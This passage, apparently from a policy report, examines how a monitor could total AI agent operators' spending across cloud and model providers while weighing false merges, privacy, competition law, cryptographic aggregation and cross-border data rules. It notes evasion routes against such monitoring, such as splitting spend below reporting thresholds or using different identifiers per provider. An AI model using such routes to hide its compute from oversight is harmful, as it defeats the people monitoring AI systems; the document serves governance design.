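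False merges have already harmed people in credit reporting. TransUnion, a US credit bureau, sold a service that compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his report said he might be on the list. His class action over similar alerts covered more than 8,000 people. Comparing dates of birth as well would have avoided many of these mistakes.

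Someone other than the analyst who made a merge should therefore review it before it leads to any serious penalty. The accused firm would need to know which of its accounts are in the group, what evidence links them to the others, and how to object. Rule 13h-1 contains a small part of this, since a broker relying on its safe harbour must have procedures for telling a suspected large trader that it may have to register.

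Explaining why accounts were linked can reveal information about other customers. If the monitor told the architect that it had merged her account with the game studio's, she would learn that the studio is a customer of B and roughly what it spends. The monitor could instead say that the link comes from a shared address and phone number, which would be enough for her to explain that they belong to a serviced office. Methods for matching customers without revealing their records would expose less, but a wrong match would still need an explanation.

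The CFTC's exemption suggests that a firm could support its claim to be independent by showing that different people make its decisions, that it uses separate systems, and that it has no access to the other company's plans. A dishonest operator could fake all of this, so the reviewer should also check sources outside the firm's control, such as its bank's record of who owns it.

An appeal needs a deadline too. US credit bureaus generally have 30 days to investigate a dispute, which is a long time for a company to be without its servers. While an appeal is pending, the provider could pause unusually large new orders and leave existing services running. This would give a dangerous fleet extra time, so the response should be stricter where the link is strong, such as when the accounts have a verified common owner.

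When an appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach every provider that received the accusation and show whether the link has ended or was never true. The CAT's guidance makes this distinction for accounts. A broker that closes an account reports the closing date and the reason "ENDED". If the account should never have been in the database, the broker sets the end date to the opening date and gives the reason "CORRECTION". For linked groups, past totals would need to be recalculated if a link was never true, but only later totals would change if it had ended. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC's November 2026 proposal would also require brokers to keep written procedures for correcting errors and review them every year.

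Appeals will correct only some errors, because the architect has good reason to complain about a false merge but the operator will not complain about a false split. A monitor that learned only from complaints would keep raising its threshold for linking accounts and miss more and more groups. To estimate how many it misses, it would have to randomly sample accounts below the threshold and check their ownership thoroughly.

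## Privacy and commercial confidentiality

The architect in the last example had done nothing wrong, but a monitor looking for the operator of the 400 agents would need her records too. Nobody knows in advance which customers belong to a large group, so adding up what one group has acquired requires records on every customer. Many customers would object to this, and so would the companies that hold the records.

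### Why the records are sensitive

An agent's records are largely records about the person it works for. Suppose a household assistant pays a clinic, a divorce lawyer and, for membership, a trade union. The minimum record described earlier contains no prompts, but it includes the time, amount and seller, which are enough to reveal all three dealings. Deleting the person's name only partly protects them, because few other people paid the same three sellers in the same week. The more people delegate to agents, the more of their daily lives these records cover.

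Collecting records only from cloud and model companies would leave out clinics and lawyers. But there are few cloud and model companies, and they see a great deal. By Synergy Research Group's estimates, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. If these three had to identify every customer, they would hold a register of who uses computing power across much of the economy.

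The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns that cloud companies forced to keep large amounts of customer data are likely to face both government orders to hand it over and cyberattacks. A database that pooled several companies' records would be a more attractive target than any one company's records. Government custody does not guarantee safety, since hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and traded on company results before they were public.

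### What usage tells a rival

Companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures secret. If a customer rents three times as many chips in spring, its cloud provider may guess that it plans to launch a product in autumn. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell AI models as well as servers, so they compete with some of their customers.

A provider that learns a customer's total spending can also work out how much its rivals sell to that customer. If the monitor told cloud A that the operator spends $55,000 a month in total, A could subtract its own $45,000 and learn that the operator spends $10,000 elsewhere. It could then offer a discount to win that business. A can learn about its rivals' sales even from a yes or no answer. If it sells a customer $5,000 of computing power and learns that the customer is above a $50,000 threshold, it knows that other companies earn more than $45,000 from that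 customer.

Competition law makes direct exchanges between providers risky. US courts consider whether shared information makes it easier for rivals to coordinate, and recent figures on individual customers in a market with few sellers are among the most suspect. For years, US agencies described a safe form of exchange in their health care guidance, which other industries also followed. An independent party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in 2023. A total for the operator of the 400 agents would have failed most of these conditions anyway, because it must be recent, only two sellers contribute, and A accounts for 82% of it.

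The information sharing that Egan and Heim suggest between cloud companies therefore needs an intermediary. The legal risk is much lower if an independent body collects the figures and returns nothing to the providers.

### Objections to the 2024 cloud proposal

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify foreign customers drew many of these objections. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit, supported the proposal's aim but objected to how it would have required companies to report and store customer data.

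The reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally bars companies that sell storage or processing to the public from giving the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions for consent and emergencies. The proposed reports on foreign customers who trained certain AI models would have needed no subpoena, order or warrant. CDT argued that the Act covers most cloud companies, that no exception applied, and that Commerce's general emergency powers could not override a specific statute. For some of the data, such as records of network addresses, even a subpoena might not be enough.

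Salgado and Litt (2024) raised the same conflict in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Salgado had run law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt had been general counsel to the US Director of National Intelligence, so the objection did not come only from privacy campaigners. Industry associations asked Commerce in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024) to clarify how the rule fitted with the Act. They added that cloud companies do not readily have the information needed for the reports on AI models.

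A standing duty to send the government every large customer's name and usage would probably meet the same objection unless Congress changed the law. A duty to keep records would not, and CDT accepted that this part of the proposal was legal. The Act also generally lets companies give customer records, other than the content of communications, to anyone except a government body. A private clearing house could therefore receive the usage figures, but passing names on to the government would raise the same problem.

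CDT argued that a cloud company would have to check whether each customer was American to find its foreign customers. A driving licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one, so many Americans would have to show a passport. Companies that expected an audit would then keep copies. CDT wanted them to destroy the documents promptly after the check, and named journalists and dissidents among the people most at risk.

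The proposal required companies to keep foreign customers' identity and payment details for two years after an account closed, along with the network address and time of every visit. CDT called this disproportionate because it applied to all foreign customers, however low the risk. It also warned that some would move to foreign providers with weaker security, where attackers might exploit them more easily.

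Much of the data that CDT criticised is not needed to calculate a total across providers. The analyst needs a verified linking key and a monthly quantity, but not a copy of a passport or a list of every login.

#### Whether the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches, sets a further limit. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that police investigating a robbery carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained phone location records from Google, even though the user had let Google store them. Older cases had left bank records and dialled phone numbers unprotected because customers had shared them with a company.

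In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) read the decision as a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the customer shared them because they wanted the company to see and use them. On this reading, an invoice for 100 GPU-hours resembles a bank record, since the cloud company needs the figure to charge the customer. An agent's activity log is more like the emails and documents to which the Court compared location records. The government would therefore have a better case for collecting billed quantities without a warrant than for collecting logs, though *Chatrie* decided neither question.

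The case also suggests that removing names may not be enough. Google first gave police anonymous data on every phone near the robbery, then more data on some of them, and names only at the end. The Court still found that there had been a search.

### Contracts that forbid storage

Some customers pay for a promise that a model provider will store nothing they write. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, and these may contain prompts and replies. Approved business customers can get *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

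In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether it was still safe to promise some customers that their data would not be retained. Anthropic decided to store data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a sophisticated attack can be spread over many requests. It expected the decision to be unpopular with customers. OpenAI kept its promise and previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic has since said it will soften its rule by letting such customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

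Neither approach would help if the user asked OpenAI the first question and Anthropic the second, because each company looks only at its own traffic.

These contracts cover what customers write, but a provider that charges by the token still has to know how many tokens each account used, so it can still calculate totals. Anthropic also keeps the results of its automatic safety checks under such agreements. The contracts do remove evidence of what the tokens were used for. In the earlier example of thirty companies whose agents divided up a computing job, the analyst could still total each company's spending but might be unable to identify the $9,000 spent on the joint job.

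### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The CAT, which links each customer's orders across US brokers, is the best available test of these objections, and critics have fought it for years.

The CAT follows an order from when a broker receives it, through any change, rerouting or cancellation, to the final trade. It took in 154 trillion such events in 2024, according to the SEC's concept release. It has no minimum order size, so it includes a person who buys one share. The original plan was to also store customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers, in a database separate from the orders. The SEC then removed the personal data in three steps, which it describes in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026).

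| Date | What brokers no longer had to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of individuals with a US social security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | Names and addresses of all other customers, including companies, and employers' tax numbers |

The January 2026 order also required the CAT's operator to delete the personal data it already held. But the SEC kept the code that each customer has across all brokers. An official who needs a name now looks up which broker reported the account and asks that broker.

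#### Objections to the code

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, argued that the code still put social security numbers at risk. The code that brokers send is a hash of the number, and the CAT keeps it. There are only a billion possible numbers, so anyone who stole the hashes could hash every possible number and look for matches. A single modern graphics chip can do this in about a second. The exchanges that run the CAT replied that the hashes sit in an isolated database that very few staff can open. Deleting them would also stop the system from recognising a customer it had seen before. The SEC sided with the exchanges.

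SIFMA, which represents brokers and banks, warned that once an official has connected a name to a code, that official can follow the person's trades at every broker indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. Better security would not solve this problem. A group of exchanges answered that the codes contain no personal information and therefore pose no privacy risk. SIFMA has the better argument, since the code exists to connect everything a customer does.

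Others thought the SEC had removed too much. CAT LLC (2025), the company through which the exchanges run the system, reports that four US senators asked for the CAT to stay as it was. They feared that without names the SEC would find it harder to understand market events and pursue wrongdoers. The SEC can still get the names through an older request system, but brokers have ten business days to answer. That system still carries names and unencrypted social security numbers, so the reform moved some of the privacy risk there.

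#### Challenges in court

The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the group has led since 2024 on behalf of two investors and a policy research organisation. The plaintiffs claim that the CAT violates their rights to free association, privacy and due process. The court had paused the case for a year at the SEC's request, and in July 2026 the SEC asked for another six months. The group argues that *Chatrie* strengthens its case, but trading records may be closer to the bank records that the Court distinguished from location data.

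Removing names has not satisfied the group, which also says that no reform could make the system lawful. It is partly worried about who might use the database in future, and so is the SEC. In the concept release, the agency asked what controls would stop a bad actor on its staff from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". According to The National Law Review, the SEC's November 2026 proposal would let only authorised regulatory staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

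The CAT also stores less data because of cost. Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* reports that the SEC approved the deletion of data older than three years, which should save $23.5 million to $32 million a year. The exchanges considered abolishing the customer code, but brokers objected that this would create new costs for them. The SEC instead approved a cheaper way to generate the code.

### Ways to collect less

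The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) suggests that a monitor can link customers across companies without holding their names centrally. Cloud and model companies could apply this to AI agents by sending the monitor a coded linking key and a monthly amount for each customer, and keeping the names themselves. The monitor would ask for a name only when the total for a code crossed the threshold. The Financial Information Forum similarly suggested to the SEC that it could use the CAT's codes to find large traders who had not registered.

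Providers could also leave small customers out of their reports, but the spending threshold for reporting has to be low. Suppose the monitor wants to find groups that spend more than $50,000 a month, and providers report only customers who spend at least $5,000. An operator could spend $4,900 at each of 40 providers, or $196,000 in total, without appearing in any report. With 40 providers, the threshold would have to be $1,250 or less to ensure that every group above $50,000 appears in at least one report. Even then, a group's reported total would omit its purchases from any provider where it spent less than the threshold.

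Leaving all records with the providers would avoid creating a central target. US securities regulators worked roughly this way before the CAT, and the SEC found that the scattered records made it impractical to follow orders across markets. The method suits investigations that start with a known suspect, but investigators couldn't use it to find an unknown operator because they wouldn't know whose records to request.

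Requiring a showing of need, such as a court order, is circular in the same way, because the best evidence that an operator deserves attention is often the total it has acquired across providers. The requirement should probably apply at a later stage. Providers could routinely send the monitor monthly amounts under coded identifiers, but the monitor would need evidence about a particular group to obtain names and activity logs. This restriction would be of little use without checks, so an independent auditor should also review which codes officials looked up and why.

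### Adding figures without revealing them

The monitor in this arrangement still sees every customer's coded spending. Cryptographers have developed methods that calculate a total without giving anyone the separate figures.

#### Secret sharing

Suppose cloud A, model API provider B and cloud C want to know the operator's total spending with all three. The operator spends $45,000 with A and $10,000 with B. C has never dealt with the operator, so its figure is $0.

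1. Each provider picks two random numbers from 0 to 99. It then chooses a third so that the last two digits of the sum are its own figure.
2. It keeps one of these *shares* and sends one to each of the other two providers.
3. Each provider adds up the three shares it now holds and announces only the last two digits.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers, and the last two digits are the total.

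| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 45 | 12 | 70 | 63 |
| B's figure, 10 | 88 | 5 | 17 |
| C's figure, 0 | 31 | 44 | 25 |
| Announced | 31 | 19 | 5 |

The announced numbers add up to 55. B received only the number 70 from A, so as far as B can tell, A's figure could be anything from 0 to 99. The method works here because the total is below 100, and real systems use a much larger range.

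Providers can still work out each other's figures from the total. If B and C combine their figures, which add up to 10, they can subtract that from the total of 55 to get A's 45. With only two providers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The total should therefore go to an outside monitor and not back to the providers.

#### Prio and the Distributed Aggregation Protocol

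In 2017, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh presented Prio, a system that applies this idea to large numbers of participants. Each participant splits its figure between a few servers run by different organisations. The figures stay secret as long as at least one of those organisations runs its server honestly.

Prio also guards against impossible figures. In the example, C could enter 80 instead of 0, which would count as −20 and cut the total from 55 to 35. Prio requires each participant to attach a proof that its hidden figure is within the permitted range, and the servers can check the proof without seeing the figure.

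The IETF has been standardizing such systems as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). A *client* splits its figure into two shares and encrypts one for each of two servers, the *leader* and the *helper*. The servers check the proof together, and each adds up the shares it receives. Each sends its sum to a *collector*, which combines the two sums into the total. DAP releases a result only if it includes a minimum number of reports, so that nobody can request a total that covers just one person.

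This minimum works well for a survey of a million phones but poorly for a total for one operator, who may have accounts at only two or three providers. With DAP, a government could learn how much computing power all agents used last month, but to find one large group it would need a separate sum for each customer.

#### Private set intersection

To calculate those separate sums, the providers must find out which customers they share. *Private set intersection* lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries are on both. Hashing the tax numbers would not be safe, for the reason brokers gave in the CAT dispute. A common method uses secret exponents instead. The example below uses numbers far too small to be secure.

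1. A and B use the same public procedure to turn each customer's tax number into another number. The operator, a customer of both, becomes 4. Another customer, who uses only B, becomes 9.
2. A chooses 3 as its secret power and B chooses 5. A raises 4 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and sends B the remainder, 18.
3. B raises 18 to the power of 5, divides by 23 and returns the remainder, 3.
4. B applies its secret power to its own two customers and sends A the remainders, 12 and 8. A applies its own power to these and gets 3 and 6.
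5. The number 3 is now on both lists, so A knows that the operator is a shared customer. The 6 has no match and tells A nothing about who the other customer is.

The order of the two powers makes no difference, so the same customer always produces the same result. In a real system, the numbers are too large for anyone to feasibly work back from the remainder.

If B shuffles the list before returning it, A learns how many customers they share but not which ones. This matters because a list of customers who also use a rival is valuable to a sales team. Another variant attaches encrypted amounts and reveals only the total for the shared customers. Google has used this to measure how much people who saw an advertisement later spent with the advertiser.

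#### Revealing only totals above a threshold

A monitor of agents would ideally learn about large groups and nothing about anyone else. Existing methods could be combined to do this roughly as follows, with two servers run by independent organisations:

1. Each provider turns its customers' tax numbers into codes with the servers' help. Each server holds half of a secret key, so neither can try every possible number by itself. The provider disguises each number first, so the servers do not see it.
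2. The provider splits each customer's monthly spending into two shares and sends one to each server, together with the code.
3. Each server adds up the shares it has for each code.
4. The servers jointly compare each hidden total with $50,000, using a calculation that produces only a yes or a no.
5. If the answer is yes, they combine their shares and give the monitor the code and the total. The monitor can then ask the providers for the customer's name under whatever legal procedure applies. The servers delete everything else.

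The architect's $28,000 and the game studio's $24,000 would stay hidden. The organisations running the servers would still see how many providers had reported each code, unless providers added dummy entries. The two organisations could also uncover everything if they worked together, so the choice of organisations matters a great deal. The industry might choose one and a civil liberties group the other.

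Poplar, a system that Boneh and colleagues published in 2021, finds values submitted by more than a set number of participants. It counts participants rather than amounts, so it could find a customer with accounts at ten providers but not one that spends $1 million at two.

### Why differential privacy does not find large groups

*Differential privacy* protects people by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that including one customer's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection.

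Suppose a monitor counts at most $60,000 of each customer's monthly spending and sets ε at 1. Laplace noise, the usual method, then changes the total by an average of $60,000 ($60,000 ÷ 1). If 10,000 customers spend $20 million between them, the error is only 0.3%. Differential privacy therefore suits population statistics, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

The same noise is too large to give a reliable result for a single customer. The operator's $55,000 would appear to exceed $50,000 only 54% of the time. A customer that had bought nothing would also appear to exceed that amount 22% of the time, so 10,000 such customers would produce about 2,200 false alarms.

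No method of adding noise can avoid this. When ε is 1, a large spender can be at most about 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as if they had bought nothing. A test that catches 90% of large spenders must therefore also flag at least 33% of customers who bought nothing. To catch the same share while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of those customers, the monitor would need to raise ε to about 10. A large spender could then be more than 20,000 times as likely to be flagged, so the noise would protect almost nobody.

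The noise could be much smaller if the guarantee covered each agent's account instead of each customer. No agent in the example spends more than $190, so noise of about that size would barely change the $55,000 total. But then the operator would have no protection as a customer, and neither would an innocent firm with 400 accounts.

### Costs and deployments

Governments and companies have used several of these methods on confidential data.

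| Project | What it combined | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Danish sugar beet auction, 2008 | Farmers' secret bids for production contracts | About 1,200 bidders, with half an hour of computing |
| Estonian education study, 2015 | Tax payments and university records | 10 million tax records and half a million education records |
| Boston pay survey, 2017 | Employers' pay data by sex and race | 114 employers with about 167,000 employees |
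| Covid-19 phone alerts, from 2020 | Usage figures from phones, through Prio | Phones in several US states |

The Danish case involved a conflict much like the one between cloud companies and their customers. The farmers sold to a single sugar company, Danisco, and did not want it to learn from their bids how well their farms were doing. Danisco, the farmers' association and a research group each ran one of three servers, and none of them could read a bid.

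Matching customers is fast. In 2016, Vladimir Kolesnikov and colleagues compared two lists of about a million entries each in 3.8 seconds, using a method that assumes both sides follow the protocol. Adding shares also takes little computation, but comparing a hidden total with a threshold takes more because the servers have to do it bit by bit. None of the projects in the table did this every month for a million customers of dozens of companies, so the cost of a full system is uncertain.

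Computing may not be the largest expense. The Financial Information Forum says the CAT's 2025 budget included about $35.5 million for its customer information system, which used hashing and ordinary databases. A cryptographic version would still need every company to report on time and in the right format, and it would still need staff to correct mistakes.

A government may not adopt a method for protecting confidential data even if it works. In 2013 Estonia's parliament passed a bill that would have required companies to declare their invoices so that the tax authority could look for fraud. The president refused to sign it, partly because it threatened business secrets. Researchers then built a prototype that compared companies' declared sales and purchases without revealing them. Parliament passed a revised law, but the tax authority collects the declarations in the ordinary way, without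 using the prototype's method.

### What cryptography cannot supply

All these protocols match customers by a linking key, so they are only as reliable as the key. If the operator used one tax number at A and another at B, as in the earlier example, the threshold protocol would reveal neither total. International company codes, such as the legal entity identifier, would not help much yet. The CAT's operators counted about 4.2 million US companies and other organisations among its customers, and fewer than 1% of them had a legal entity identifier. Among foreign organisations, about 75% had neither that identifier nor a US employer number.

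Cryptography also can't ensure that a provider reports truthfully. Prio would reject a negative figure, but if A reported $4,000 instead of $45,000, the proof would succeed because $4,000 is a possible amount. Secrecy makes such errors harder to notice because no analyst sees the figures. Providers could publish hashes of their records, as with activity logs, and let auditors compare a random sample with invoices and payments, though the auditors would have to see some customers' data.

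A protocol also doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the threshold, which the servers could lower from $50,000 to $5,000 by changing one number. Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos uploaded from iPhones against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. Its design combined private set intersection with secret sharing, so that Apple could not read anything about an account with fewer than about 30 matches. Critics worried less about the mathematics than about governments demanding that Apple search for other images, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A monitor of agents could expect the same suspicion. To reduce it, the monitor could publish the threshold and have each server's operator refuse to run the comparison at any other value, so that lowering the threshold would require the consent of two independent organisations.

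## Sharing records across jurisdictions

The threshold calculation in the previous section requires every provider to send figures to the same two servers. If the providers are in different countries, some of them may break the law by doing so.

### One group in three countries

Suppose the operator of the 400 agents is a German company. It rents servers in Shanghai from cloud A, a Chinese company, for $45,000 a month, and buys $10,000 of model access from provider B in the United States. It pays both from a bank account in Frankfurt.

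| Country | Who holds the records | What they show | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cloud A | $45,000, with the number of chips and hours | Purchases from B |
| United States | Provider B | $10,000, with the number of tokens | Purchases from A |
| Germany | The bank | $55,000 in payments, and who owns the company | What the money bought |

An official in any of these countries needs a legal reason to look at the records, such as a criminal investigation or a tax audit. Running 400 agents is not a crime, so it would not by itself justify a criminal investigation. The official needs a separate legal basis to send the records abroad.

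#### From Germany

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of personal data out of the European Economic Area. It protects people, not companies, so the operator's monthly total is mostly outside its scope. It does cover the owners' names, and it covers the entire bill if the customer is a household or a freelancer.

The bank needs one of a few legal grounds to send such data. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme, not government agencies. The Commission has made no such decision for China. The bank could also use approved contract terms or, in narrow cases, rely on an important public interest that European law recognises. An order from a foreign court or agency is not enough by itself. German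 police and prosecutors follow a separate EU directive with similar limits.

Replacing names with codes may make records easier to share across borders. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A foreign monitor that received only codes and amounts might be such a recipient, at least until it requested a name. But that same month, the EU's Data Act began to require cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. A European cloud company therefore can't assume that it may send records abroad just because they contain no names.

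#### From the United States

The Stored Communications Act limits what B may give the US government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US company that receives a valid order must hand over records it controls, wherever it stores them. If the operator had rented from an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, a US prosecutor could demand the records from the company's headquarters, even though the GDPR might forbid the company to send them. The prosecutor can't use the Act to compel cloud A to hand over records unless A is subject to US jurisdiction.

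The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to US companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU has been negotiating one. Each order must concern a serious crime and name a specific target, such as a person or an account. An investigator could use an order to learn more about a known suspect, but not to ask B for a list of its largest customers.

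#### From China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country to give any data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without government approval. A could not send even an anonymous total to a German prosecutor without that approval. Companies also need a security assessment before they export "important data", roughly data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Since March 2024, they need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so.

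The operator can still download its own bills from A and B and show them to the German authorities, which avoids most of the legal difficulty for honest customers. Providers could also ask customers at sign-up for permission to share their usage figures, but an operator with something to hide would choose providers that don't ask.

#### Mutual legal assistance

The traditional way to get records from another country is a request for *mutual legal assistance*. A German prosecutor who wanted B's records would send the request to the US Justice Department, which would check it and pass it to an American prosecutor, who would ask a court for an order. The records would come back along the same route. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

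If B deletes its logs after 30 days, they will be gone long before then. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one member can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a full request. Germany and the United States are members, but China is not. These requests also require a suspected crime, and countries often require that the act be a crime in both places.

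Inside the EU, the process is now much faster. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state has been able to order records directly from a provider in another, with a deadline of ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can use these orders to investigate a group that rents in France and pays from Germany, but only if someone already suspects the group.

### A central store, a central index or totals only

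Financial regulators have tried to solve a similar problem for derivatives that two parties trade directly instead of on an exchange. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all such contracts to databases called *trade repositories*. The contracts cross borders, but each repository holds only some of them. By early 2014, 22 repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or had announced plans to operate, and no authority could see the whole market.

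In its *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, considered three ways to combine the records. The first was a central database that regularly copied records from every repository. The second was a central index of which repository held what, with the records staying in place until an authority needed them. In the third, each authority would collect raw records from the repositories and combine them itself, as authorities already did.

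The study distinguished records gathered in one place from figures already summed by category, which identify nobody, but exchanging only totals was not one of the three options. For AI agents, countries that refuse to share customer records might still agree to share totals.

| Design | What crosses the border | How well it finds an unknown group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Every record | Well | One keeper holds everything |
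| Central index | Coded customer lists, then selected records | Poorly, unless the index also shows amounts | Any country can refuse when asked for the records |
| Totals for each coded customer | One amount per code | Well, if every country uses the same codes | Nobody can check the amounts or remove duplicates afterwards |
| National totals | One amount per country or resource | Not at all | It says nothing about any one customer |

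An index would show the operator's code in China, the United States and Germany, but thousands of ordinary exporters would also appear in all three. An authority would have to retrieve all their records to find out which of them spend $50 a month and which $50,000. Adding a rough spending band to each entry would solve this but reveal more.

Adding the countries' totals together would count some purchases twice, because Germany's figure would cover the same purchases as China's and the United States', and nobody can remove the overlap from the totals alone. The countries could agree to count only what sellers report, but then they couldn't use German payment records as a backup if China stopped reporting.

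The FSB found the same kind of double counting in derivatives. If the two parties to a contract report it in different countries, the combined data contain it twice. National rules made the duplicates harder to recognise, because some countries required reports from both parties and others from only one. Under either of the FSB's centralised designs, the central body would remove duplicates while it still had access to individual contracts. A system for agents that uses totals would have to remove duplicates before summing, perhaps with the cryptographic methods described earlier.

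In September 2014, the FSB (2014) concluded that the store and the index were both "highly preferable" to having each authority collect raw records. It acknowledged that raw collection was the only option available and met only part of the authorities' needs. All three designs would need common identifiers for the company, the transaction and the product, which correspond to the linking key, transaction reference and resource field in the minimum record for agents. The FSB's final report (2014) urged governments to study the necessary legal changes before building a central system, but not to delay building it until the identifiers were ready.

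### What happened to the derivatives data

The identifiers took years to come into use. *Global Developments in OTC Derivatives Standardisation* (Derivatives Service Bureau, 2024) dates the international standard for the legal entity identifier, the code for companies, to 2012. Hong Kong gave firms until 29 September 2025 to start using the transaction and product codes, eleven years after the FSB had called them critical. *HKMA's Trade Reporting Rewrite* (Subramanian, 2025) reports that this would bring Hong Kong into line with the United States, Britain, the EU, Singapore, Australia and Japan.

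According to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018), 22 of its 25 member jurisdictions had dealt with the laws that kept firms from reporting trades in full. In Mexico, secrecy rules still blocked some reports even if the customer consented. Saudi Arabia required its central bank's approval for reports to foreign repositories. China's authorities said that no legal barrier existed, but some firms disagreed.

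Where secrecy laws prevented full reporting, some regulators let firms *mask* a trade, which means reporting it without the other party's name. In the jurisdictions that supplied figures, masked trades made up at most 3.4% of open trades and tended to be small, but at one repository they accounted for 11% of the value of equity derivatives. The reported figures may be too low. The EU authorities reported no masking, because EU law forbids it, yet firms told the FSB that the laws of 54 jurisdictions had led them to mask trades reportable in the EU.

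Masking names would damage totals for AI agents more than it damages a regulator's study of a whole market, which can tolerate a few small trades without names. A monitor looking for one large group cannot assume that the missing names belong to small customers, because a group that wants to hide has the strongest reason to buy where masking is allowed.

Foreign authorities' access to records lagged behind reporting. Until December 2015, US law required them to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see American data. The EU offered direct access to countries that had their own repositories, but only under an international agreement, and by 2018 no country had sought access on those terms. China had signed an arrangement with Hong Kong's monetary authority but had no general legal framework for sharing its records with foreign authorities.

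The central system apparently never followed. In July 2025, the FSB (2025) set out a plan for a task force on financial firms other than banks, partly to explore "whether and how" authorities could share data. Derivatives regulators had a G20 commitment, existing repositories and fairly standard contracts, none of which a monitor of AI agents would have at the start. Common identifiers are still a sensible first step, because domestic monitors could use them even if no international system followed.

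### Exchange on request

The Egmont Group offers a less ambitious model. It is a network of more than 170 *financial intelligence units*, the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The group has no central database of these reports. A unit that needs information explains the case in a request sent over a secure network. The other unit then searches its own records and, under the group's guidance, should reply within a month if possible. Units can also send information without being asked. The recipient may not pass the information on or use it for another purpose without the sender's permission.

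If agencies with access to usage records worked this way, the German agency would notice $55,000 a month going to A and B. Knowing where the money went, it could then ask its Chinese and American counterparts how many chips and tokens the operator had bought. If the operator paid A from a Chinese account and B from an American one, the German agency would have no payments to start from.

The EU partly remedies this with its own network, FIU.net, which lets units compare coded lists of names to find out whether another country has a record on the same person. This works like a small index, and neither side has to reveal its full list.

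Egmont's rules make it easier for countries to take part, because each keeps its records and can refuse a request. But somebody must already have a suspicion before making a request, so the rules work poorly for finding unknown groups. China's unit has long been outside Egmont, so even a close copy of Egmont might not include the country where A operates.

### What exists in late 2026

The US rule on remote access to chips comes closest to collecting usage data across borders. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that it applies to whoever possesses the chips, even a company that had no part in the original export. A company does not necessarily avoid the rule by combining American chips with foreign components. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to investigate who owns its customers to satisfy an American regulator.

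Even so, most of this information stays with the data centres and their suppliers. The US government receives figures on the computing power supplied to a named customer only in limited cases, and the rule does not appear to provide for sharing them with other governments. A Malaysian regulator that wanted these figures would have to ask data centres in Malaysia.

National identity schemes for agents include no usage data. Biometric Update reports that Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities and that China has announced a unified identity framework for them. If the two countries issue different identifiers, someone will have to match the identifiers before linking any purchases.

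#### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published version of the agreement. Both versions describe a channel for communication about incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, though the White House refers to "SI" (super intelligence) incidents and China's State Council to "AI" incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and did not settle which incidents would qualify or what information each side would provide.

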